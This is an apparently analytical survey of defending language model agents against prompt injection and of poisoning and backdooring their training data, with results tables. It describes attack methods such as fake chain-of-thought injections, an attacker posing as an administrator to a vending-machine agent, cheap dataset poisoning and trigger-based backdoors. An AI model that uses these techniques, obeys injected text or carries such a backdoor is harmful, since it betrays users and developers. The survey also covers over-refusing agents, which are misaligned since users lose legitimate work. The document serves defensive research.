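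Other researchers are looking for ways to find an agent's weaknesses with less computation, which could ease the main bottleneck in repeated rounds of defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches, without training an attacker, for varied situations in which a fixed agent fails. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies models that generate game moves. One of its attacks picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. Both methods could supply training examples, but an agent that handles those examples would still need to be tested against a new attacker.

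In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents revised attack and defence programs for simulated robots over eight rounds. A simulated car reached its goal in 18 of 40 matches, ran out of time in 16 and crashed in 6. The 18 successes are hard to interpret because the researchers did not run the same attacks on an undefended car, and some of those attacks may have been weak. For a walking robot, they did run each attack without the defence, and they excluded from the scores any attack that failed to disrupt the undefended robot.

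## Training language model agents against injected instructions

Developers train language model agents against prompt injection much as researchers trained KataGo against hostile opponents, by including successful attacks in training. Unlike a Go program, which can treat every opposing move as hostile, an agent that summarises an email has to use the email's contents while ignoring any instructions planted in it.

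### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model reads its whole context as one sequence of tokens. The harness marks which parts come from the developer, the user and the tools, but nothing outside the model makes it treat them differently. So the model has to learn from examples that a command in a tool result carries no authority.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker disguised a search result as the agent's own chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The text contained reasoning about an invented policy and ended with a command to send user data to an outside server. The agent then referred to the passage as its own earlier reasoning and ran the command. This suggests that a model identifies the source of a passage partly by its style, not only by the markers around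 it.

A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that refuses whenever something looks suspicious can't complete the user's task, because the data it needs appear alongside the injected instructions. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures utility both on clean data and under attack. Utility under attack means little without the attack success rate, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run.

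### Ranking the sources of instructions

The usual remedy is to teach the model an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that OpenAI researchers set out in 2024. System messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and text returned by tools. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one. If the developer forbids revealing a password, the model should not reveal it in response to instructions from a user or a web page. The model may use facts from a tool result to complete the user's task, but it should not start a new task because the tool result contains an instruction to do so.

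The model still has to recognise a conflict. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a small web application, and the agent ran the project's checks. The attacker altered the output to report that the check script lacked a required step. That step would have downloaded and run the attacker's code. GPT-5.5 added it, while GPT-5.6 left the script unchanged and ran the underlying checking tool directly. Users often want an agent to make repairs that an error message suggests, so a model that ignored every suggestion in a tool result would perform poorly at programming.

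Models can also fail to follow the instruction hierarchy even after training on it. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model with public weights, to follow the hierarchy, but in He and colleagues' tests, five kinds of static attack still succeeded against the model 47 per cent of the time on average.

### Training on fixed attacks

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign all train on injections that people wrote by hand or generated from templates. StruQ uses supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy example answers. As He and colleagues describe this kind of training, the developer first records the actions *a*ₜ that the undefended agent takes on clean data. Training then inserts an attack into the data and minimises

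*L* = −Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *H*′ₜ)

where *H*′ₜ is the context with the attack in it. The loss falls as the agent becomes more likely to act as if the attack were not there.

SecAlign and Meta SecAlign use preference optimisation. Each training example pairs an answer that follows the user's instruction with one that follows the injected instruction, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second.

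These methods take little computation because a developer can fill in templates without running a search or training a second model. They also work well against attacks similar to those used in training. On a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, He and colleagues found that static attacks succeeded 0.8 per cent of the time with Meta SecAlign and 13.5 per cent without it. The defended agent completed 30 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 40 per cent.

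Overfitting to known attack styles becomes apparent when the attacker stops using templates. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks on Meta SecAlign succeeded in 96 per cent of cases. The stronger of two automated searches run against it by He and colleagues succeeded in only 12.5 per cent. But their attacking model had just 4 billion parameters, and the same search defeated the undefended Llama agent in only 17.5 per cent of cases, so the result doesn't show how much the defence helps against a capable attacker.

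Fixed tests also stop being informative once every model passes them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that model's August update, covers known attacks that arrive through connectors (links to services such as email). GPT-5.6 Sol and three earlier versions of OpenAI's models each resisted 99.8 to 100 per cent of these attacks. OpenAI retired the test the following month.

### Searching for attacks to train on

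To go beyond templates, developers use a second model to search for attacks, then train the agent on the ones that succeed. As an example, He et al. cite Google's 2025 work on hardening Gemini. Wallace et al. count that work among earlier methods whose attackers were either prompted models or models trained on narrow goals in few environments. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent.

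Reinforcement learning suits this job because one trained attacker can write thousands of attacks for different tasks. In the version that He and colleagues use, the attacker writes a group of candidates for each task, and each earns a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The program then calculates

*A* = (*r* − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes candidates with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely.

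Rewarding an attacker only for success encourages it to find one trick and repeat it. He et al. compared two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights. PISmith succeeded against the model on 69 per cent of 560 training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33 per cent. PISmith also collected more successful attacks, 7,132 compared with 4,282, but they made worse training data. After the model was trained on PISmith's attacks with reinforcement learning, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded in 47.5 per cent of cases, compared with 27.5 per cent after training on RL-Hammer's. The more successful attacker produced the worse training data in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

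Training already encouraged both attackers to vary their output, but only in wording or choice of tokens. RL-Hammer could earn its variety reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while using the same trick. To measure variety of strategy, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They condensed these descriptions into 32 basic strategies, such as pretending that the user's task is finished and then starting another. A grading model scored, from 0 to 1, how well the known strategies explained a new attack. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's strategies levelled off at about 0.2 on unfamiliar attacks, and PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first 50 training steps.

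Their own method, PIPETTE, adds a reward for new strategies,

*r*(new) = *S* × (1 − *E*)

where *S* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise, and *E* is the score for how well known strategies explain it. The attacker earns this reward only for attacks that work and differ from earlier ones. The program rebuilds the list of strategies every 25 steps, so repeating a new trick soon stops paying. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on these attacks by the same reinforcement learning, the strongest unfamiliar attack succeeded in 20 per cent of cases. Supervised fine-tuning on them lowered the figure to 2.5 per cent.

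Variety of strategy could plausibly explain the improvement, but the experiment does not isolate its effect because the three attackers also differed in how they sampled tasks and how many attacks they collected. The researchers also did not check the grading model against human judgement.

### Keeping the agent useful

Training on attacks can also teach an agent to give up on ordinary tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of these tasks that a Llama agent completed from 40 to 15 per cent. He et al. suggest that the recorded examples give an agent no feedback when it departs from them, so it may learn to abandon a task whenever harmless text contains a command. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but the usual reward is a single score for the whole run, so an agent that ignores the attack but stops too early scores zero, the same as one that obeys the attacker.

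PIPETTE makes two changes to this training. First, the agent learns to make two checks in its reasoning before each action: whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether every planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised. Second, the program scores each token *y* that the agent writes after reading an attack,

*r*(*y*) = log [*p*(*y* | told to ignore the attack) / *p*(*y* | told to obey it)]

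During training, the developer knows which text is the attack. The program can therefore add an instruction either to ignore the attack or to obey it, and calculate how likely the same model is to write *y* in each case. A token's score is positive if it fits the user's task and negative if it fits the attacker's.

On Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning with a single score per run lowered the success rate of one unfamiliar static attack from 46 to 4 per cent, but utility on clean tasks fell from 62 to 60 per cent. With both changes, the attack success rate was 1 per cent and utility rose to 65 per cent.

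The table shows how the complete method performed on AgentDojo against two search programs, each with about 250 attempts per case. One explores a tree of rewritten attacks, and the other evolves a population of them. SecOPD, a rival defence, trains an agent to imitate a teacher model that sees the data without the attack.

| Model | Defence | Tree search succeeds | Evolutionary search succeeds | Utility without attack |
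|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy | 50% | 92.5% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5% | 10% | 49% |

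PIPETTE had the lowest attack success rates on all three models, with little or no loss of utility, and it takes a modest amount of compute. The attacker generates 72 candidate attacks at each of 250 steps, 18,000 in all, and the agent then trains for 200 steps of 72 runs each.

The results are less certain than they appear in the table. The researchers ran the searches on only 40 cases, so a single success changes a rate by 2.5 percentage points. The evolutionary search on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in four of the 40 cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 24 per cent. The search programs also had access to the agent's behaviour but not to a description of PIPETTE. An attacker who knew about its two checks could try to plant reasoning that appears to have passed them. Finally, the attacker that supplied the training data practised only against the undefended model,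 so it could not find weaknesses that remained, or first appeared, after training.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play against defenders that were learning at the same time. The developers started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. Wallace and colleagues describe each round of training as follows.

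1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defending models. Most tasks come from the ordinary training of OpenAI's models, so the attacks cover the same range of work.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as one search result, the body of an email or a downloaded report, and sets a goal, such as stealing a password or deleting a directory. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the text it may change. It cannot edit privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent.
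3. The attacker writes a draft and tries it on the defender. It gets back the defender's actions, comments from judging models and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. It can revise and retry until it submits a final version.
4. Programs and judging models check that the final attack follows the rules, for instance on length and format. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack and lets the defender continue from that point.
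6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

The third step makes a large difference. In an experiment using an attacker with no special training, revising one attack after each reply worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, especially when many attempts were allowed.

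The fourth step is necessary because an attacker that learns from rewards will exploit any fault in the test. For example, it could rewrite a whole search tool, which no real outsider could do. The checks still miss some cases. In one task, a system message banned Unicode symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, so any normal answer would technically break the rule. Such failures result from an unclear rule rather than an insecure model, and training on many of them could teach a defender to refuse ordinary requests.

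### Why OpenAI used several defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders, each robust to different attacks, no single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to find each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues tested this with nine fixed defenders. Attacks developed against one defender did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each.

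The defenders also need to keep training. When only the attacker trained, it mainly learned to beat the defenders it had trained against, and it was more likely to settle on one style of attack. In self-play, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. The attacker used simple commands to ignore previous instructions early in training and developed fake chains of thought later.

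A controlled experiment with a smaller defender supports the method more directly. Defenders trained against a learning attacker resisted unfamiliar direct injections, which come from the user, better than those trained against a fixed attacker. This held even when the fixed attacker could query the defender and revise its attacks.

GPT-Red also performs well outside its training tasks. On a copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, it found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper. In another test, it attacked an agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator, cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell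 at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. Human attackers are still needed because, as Wallace and colleagues note, people may invent kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks by GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red again in most of the tests. Most of the results therefore measure how well GPT-5.6 resists an attacker it was trained against.

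In one test, the developers measured how often each attack in a set generated by GPT-Red succeeded against a defending model. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each kind of work, such as web search, and excluded all agentic coding from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50 per cent of the attacks on every held-out set, and 89 per cent on the set where it did best.

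These figures show that what the model learned from weak attacks carried over to stronger ones and to unfamiliar tasks. The failure rates, up to half on the worst set, do not estimate the risk in ordinary use, because the developers had selected attacks that already worked and some of the scoring was wrong or ambiguous. The figures also cannot show how well GPT-5.6 would resist a different attacker, because GPT-Red wrote both the weaker and the stronger attacks, which probably share many methods.

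In a second test, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the copy of the human contest and could query the model and revise its attacks. OpenAI switched off the other safeguards that protect its products. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average attack success rates of 3.77 per cent against the Sol version of the model, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna.

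These are rates per attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 18 at a success rate of 3.77 per cent would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. The share of scenarios in which GPT-Red ever succeeded would be a more direct measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. That share was 84 per cent for GPT-5.1, but for GPT-5.6 Wallace and colleagues report the average over attempts instead.

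GPT-Red also finished training before GPT-5.6 existed, so it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. As in Go, the harder test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's published tests do not include this.

In a third test, GPT-5.6 resisted every attack from the original human contest. One attack appeared to succeed, but a manual check showed a scoring error. The test is useful for catching regressions but is weak evidence of security. Recent Gemini models also resist nearly all of these old attacks, yet Gemini 4 Argon still failed in many scenarios against a swarm of attacking models.

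GPT-5.6 improved most against direct injections. It resisted 95.9 per cent of a set of fake chain-of-thought attacks, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports that Sol failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. Attacks through tool results also use fake chains of thought, so the improvement matters there too. But agents are exposed mainly through third-party text, where Sol's failure rate was about 75 times as high.

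It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways and OpenAI did not publish results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Models released between the two had already been trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. The controlled experiment on the smaller model is the best evidence that the method works.

OpenAI also writes that the training left normal capabilities unaffected and did not make the model refuse legitimate requests, but it gives no figures. An owner can check this by running the same ordinary tasks on the old and new models. Some tasks should involve harmless text that contains commands, such as a recipe or installation steps, since overcautious agents are most likely to fail on those.

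### What newer models' reports add

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes further training with the same approach. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 99.99 per cent of direct injections.

The card also includes a test by Gray Swan, an outside security company, using 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The failure rate fell by a factor of 18 against OpenAI's own attacker, but by a factor of about 3 on Gray Swan's attacks.

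Part of this difference arises because one test counts single attempts and the other counts groups of 15. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's figures would imply a 44 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol and a 3 per cent chance against GPT-6 Astra, which is still a fourteenfold improvement. The attacks and tasks also differ, and Gray Swan tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards switched on. Even so, the comparison is consistent with the concern that a model looks most secure against the attacker that helped to train it. The outside test is the better guide to how the model would perform against unfamiliar attackers.

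Anthropic's recent models have also become harder to attack. The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0 per cent of cases against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, compared with 5.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8. Gray Swan adds attacks to the benchmark over time, so these figures may not be comparable with those for GPT-6 Astra.

### Images, screens and long conversations

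Training protects an agent best in the kinds of situation it covered. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less practice with images and attacks that span several turns. For images, they gave it an image generator and required it to submit a finished picture. A picture that replaced one the user needed had to preserve the relevant facts. In one example, GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt containing a web address that would leak data.

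An average across all kinds of work, or a result from only one kind, can hide large differences in how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never succeeded in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, attacks succeeded on the first attempt in 17.8 per cent of cases and within 200 attempts in 78.6 per cent.

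Results for agents that use screens and browsers should also be reported separately for the model and the software around it. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. Most of the protection in that test therefore came from the safeguards, and a browser agent built on the same model without them would lack that protection. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but this figure is for the complete product and does not measure how much the model's training contributed.

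Resistance to attacks over long conversations is harder to assess from published figures. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks over several turns better than earlier models did, even when the attackers were quite different from those used in training. In those tests, the attacker was the user and sought harmful advice. This differs from an attack that plants text in several emails over a week, where each message can look harmless and the agent may combine them only later. Testing for such attacks requires runs in which the attacker controls more than one tool result, but GPT-Red's standard threat model lets the attacker change only a single tool response or a small set of files.

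## Securing the data an agent learns from

Training an agent on attacks offers little protection if an attacker can add to its training data. Poisoned data can give the agent a backdoor that stays hidden until a trigger appears.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose a developer trains a shopping agent on recorded tasks. Each record pairs what the agent observed with the action it should take. An attacker has added the last two records in this table.

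| Observation | Recorded action |
|---|---|
| The user wants a kettle; the page shows a kettle | Click "Add to basket" |
| The user wants to return shoes; the page shows the order | Click "Return item" |
| The user wants a kettle; the page shows a kettle and contains a hidden label | Send the user's request to an outside server |
| The user wants to return shoes; the page shows the order and contains the same hidden label | Send the user's request to an outside server |

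Training raises the probability of each recorded action given its observation. The user's request and the visible page are the same in the clean and poisoned records, so they can't explain why the action changes. Only the label predicts the change, and training adjusts the weights until the label alone switches the action. For a trigger *t* and an observation *o*, the agent learns

π(*o*) = the attacker's action if *o* contains *t*, and the normal action otherwise

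The clean records also help the attacker. They teach the agent to behave normally whenever the label is absent, so ordinary tests reveal nothing.

A trigger can look ordinary. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes poisoned records in which the trigger is the user's location, a range of network addresses, or the language or formality of the request. One of the triggers is Reykjavik, and a developer can't remove every record that mentions the city.

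### Who can plant data, and at what price

In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains from an image dataset's list of web addresses and serves different images to anyone who downloads the dataset later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

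An attack can succeed with far fewer images. In a private simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained a model to match images with text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60 per cent of the time. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

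Wikipedia is vulnerable to a different attack, called frontrunning. Many developers train on snapshots of the site, which a program takes on a fixed schedule and in a predictable order. Moderators usually remove vandalism quickly, but an attacker can edit an article shortly before the program copies it, leaving them too little time to act. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of the documents in an English snapshot, although bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real share lower.

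### How few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested earlier researchers' assumption that a poisoner needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make the largest models the hardest to attack. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

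The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest training set had 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

(250 × 1,680) / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

This is about one token in 620,000. An attacker who needed to supply 0.1 per cent of the same training set would have to plant about 155,000 documents.

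The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might take more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their results show that an attacker can plant a backdoor with few documents, but they did not measure how often one would reach a finished product.

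### Poisoned records of an agent's actions

Developers often train a cheaper model on records of a strong "teacher" model carrying out tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) attacked this process at three points, each time aiming to make the trained agent send private information to an outside server whenever a trigger appeared.

The first attack altered the records directly. With 4,000 clean records for a customer-service agent, 40 poisoned records had no effect, but the attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time with 80 and 97 per cent of the time with 100. For a web agent with about 45,000 clean records, the attack began to work at 225 poisoned records and succeeded 99 per cent of the time at 454. The poisoned agents completed ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data. Triggers that read like normal page text were much easier to learn than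 random strings. When 5 per cent of the records were poisoned, a 100-token trigger worked 98 per cent of the time if it was meaningful and 8 per cent if it was random.

The researchers then poisoned the records indirectly, by planting prompt injections in the tools and web pages that the teacher used. Some of the injections worked on the teacher, and its records taught the student to obey them too. Training on these records raised the injections' success rate against the student from 17 to 100 per cent in customer service and from 41 to 92 per cent on the web. A developer who trains a student on records of a teacher using the open web can therefore make the student reliably vulnerable to attacks that only occasionally work on the teacher.

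The third point of attack was the base model. The researchers took a model that already contained a backdoor and fine-tuned it on thousands of clean records. The backdoor still worked more than 90 per cent of the time in customer service and every time on the web.

### Poisoned rewards

An agent that learns by trial and error produces its own training data, so an attacker may have to break into the system on which it trains. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, assume that the attacker has done so. After each practice run, the attacker's program selects a small share of the steps, adds the trigger to those observations and changes the reward at each one to

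*r*ₜ = ±*c* − αγ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁)

The sign is positive if the agent took the attacker's chosen action and negative otherwise. *V* is an estimate of the return from the next step onwards, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how much of that later return to subtract. The subtraction cancels the consequences of the action, so the chosen action earns the most even if it leads to a crash. The program also adjusts the previous step's reward so that the change does not affect what the agent learns about ordinary situations.

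In six simulated tasks, including driving, trading and video games, the trigger produced the chosen action every time. Without the trigger, the agents earned at least 96.5 per cent of the normal return. In the game Breakout, the program could reduce the share of altered observations to 0.001 per cent. Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating the training system and suggest that unusually large rewards might reveal the attack.

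### Choosing sources

A developer can reduce the risk of poisoning at each stage of the pipeline, starting with the choice of sources. Using only sources with known owners stops attackers who rely on a web crawler to find their pages. Recording agents on a private copy of a website prevents outsiders from planting injections in its pages.

This does not stop an attacker who can edit a trusted source such as Wikipedia, or a contractor who supplies poisoned records. A downloaded base model is also a source, and its user usually cannot inspect the data it was trained on. For data from the open web, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. The attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the developer would lose material that appears only once.

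### Freezing and hashing copies

Publishers can stop split-view poisoning by including a hash of each file, so that users can discard any download that does not match. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now include such hashes, but three released after their warning did not.

Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would discard about 60 per cent of the images still online. A perceptual hash, which tolerates resizing and similar edits, would keep more of them, but attackers can alter an image without changing its perceptual hash. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping their own copy from the start, if storage costs and copyright allow.

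A hash cannot reveal poisoned data that was already present when the publisher calculated it, so defending against frontrunning requires a delay. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikipedia held each snapshot and applied corrections from trusted moderators, it would catch 50 per cent of malicious edits with a five-minute delay and 90 per cent with a one-day delay. Attackers could still target articles that few people watch or make changes too subtle for a moderator to notice. Hashing stored files also does not protect against SleeperNets, which alters data during training.

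### Signing data and recording provenance

An attacker who can replace both a file and its published hash can pass a hash check. A digital signature prevents this, because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. A provenance record shows where each item came from, who could have changed it and which models trained on it. In May 2025, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published the guidance *AI Data Security*, which recommends hashes, signatures and provenance tracking.

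Signatures stop impostors and expose tampering in storage or transit, but a supplier can still sign poisoned data, either deliberately or because an injection fooled its teacher agent. As *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out, signatures, hashes and provenance records make a system more transparent but do not establish that it behaves safely. Provenance records are most useful after someone discovers poisoned data, because developers can use them to find the other items from the same source and every model trained on them.

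### Filtering the data

Boisvert and colleagues tested four general-purpose safety filters on their poisoned records. The table shows the share of poisoned records each filter caught, followed by the share of clean records it wrongly flagged.

| Filter | Altered records, web | Altered records, customer service | Injected teacher, web | Injected teacher, customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
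| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

Most of these filters could barely distinguish poisoned records from clean ones. A call to an outside server may be a normal part of one task and data theft in another, so recognising the attack requires understanding the task. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service records because they contained addresses and card numbers.

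AprielGuard's detection rate of 69 per cent is the best result, but it was measured on records that still contained the injected instructions. Even at that rate, more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned records would have passed the filter, and the attack on the web agent had begun to work at 225.

These tests were static, since every filter faced the same records. An attacker who knows the filter can test documents against a copy of it and plant only those that pass. An attacker without a copy can plant more documents. If 250 have to get through, a filter that catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents raises the number the attacker must plant to 2,500, which is still a tiny share of a large training set. Filtering can also miss poison that doesn't display the harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that teaches a model to give chosen responses to particular prompts, although neither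 appears in the training data.

### Limiting the influence of any one source

A cap on how much each website or supplier can contribute stops an attacker from planting hundreds of documents through one source, but it does not stop an attacker who controls many sources. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a certified defence that instead limits the influence of each record, whatever the attacker writes in it.

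The method hashes each training record and uses the hash to assign the record to one of *k* parts. The assignment depends only on the record's content, so adding or removing a record cannot move the others. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every input.

Suppose that 70 of 100 models vote to approve a refund and 30 vote to refuse it. An inserted or deleted record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The number of poisoned records that cannot change the answer is therefore

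(70 − 30) / 2 = 20

After 20 such changes the vote is tied at 50 to 50, and a fixed rule decides the result. If that rule favours the runner-up, only 19 changes are safe. Replacing a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, which can affect two parts, so the vote can withstand only 10 replacements, or 9 if the runner-up wins ties.

The guarantee covers every training set that differs from the current one by at most 20 insertions or deletions. If an attacker has planted no more than 20 records, the clean training set is one of these and would have produced the same answer, so the developer does not need to know which records are clean. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors, provided the trigger does not also fool models trained on clean data.

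### What voting costs

Splitting the data makes each model less accurate. Levine and Feizi tested the method on three image sets, including CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs) and MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits). The last column shows how many insertions or deletions the method could tolerate for at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy without poisoning | Tolerated changes |
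|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 45% | None |

The method works well for handwritten digits because a model can learn them from a few dozen examples. Photographs are harder to learn, and adding models beyond a certain point reduces both accuracy and protection. The owner must also run every model for each decision.

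The drawback would be much greater for a large language model. Even a unanimous vote of *k* models tolerates at most *k*/2 planted records, so resisting 250 planted documents would take at least 500 models. Dividing the 260 billion tokens of the largest training set used by Souly and colleagues among 500 models would give each about 520 million.

Later work has improved the guarantee without removing this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record to train several models, in a pattern that can certify predictions against more changes to the training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient learning method comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

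A developer could also assign records to parts by source. All the documents from one supplier would then affect only one model, and a 70 to 30 vote would withstand 20 corrupted suppliers, however many documents each contributed. This would work only if attackers could not forge a record's source, so it depends on reliable signatures.

### Voting on an agent's actions

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to policies that learn from recorded runs. It assigns each complete run to one part of the data, trains a policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. It can certify individual actions in the same way as a classifier's answers. It can also calculate a lower limit on the return by following every action an attacker could force, although this calculation assumes the environment has no randomness.

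An agent's security is limited by its closest vote on an important action. A vote of 70 to 30 withstands 20 planted runs, but a vote of 52 to 48 withstands only 2, and changing that one action may be enough to ruin the agent's run. In Pong, for example, the critical moment comes just before the ball reaches the paddle. Adding up votes over several recent steps strengthened the guarantee in Freeway, a game where the best action tends to stay the same from one step to the next. It often weakened the guarantee in Breakout and in simulated motorway driving, where the best action changes more quickly.

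Wu and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if an attacker changes too many runs or modifies the training program. It therefore does not protect against an attacker with the access that SleeperNets requires.

### Testing the trained model for backdoors

Some detectors search a finished model for signs of a trigger. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* tries to make a model reproduce memorised poisoned training examples, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21 per cent.

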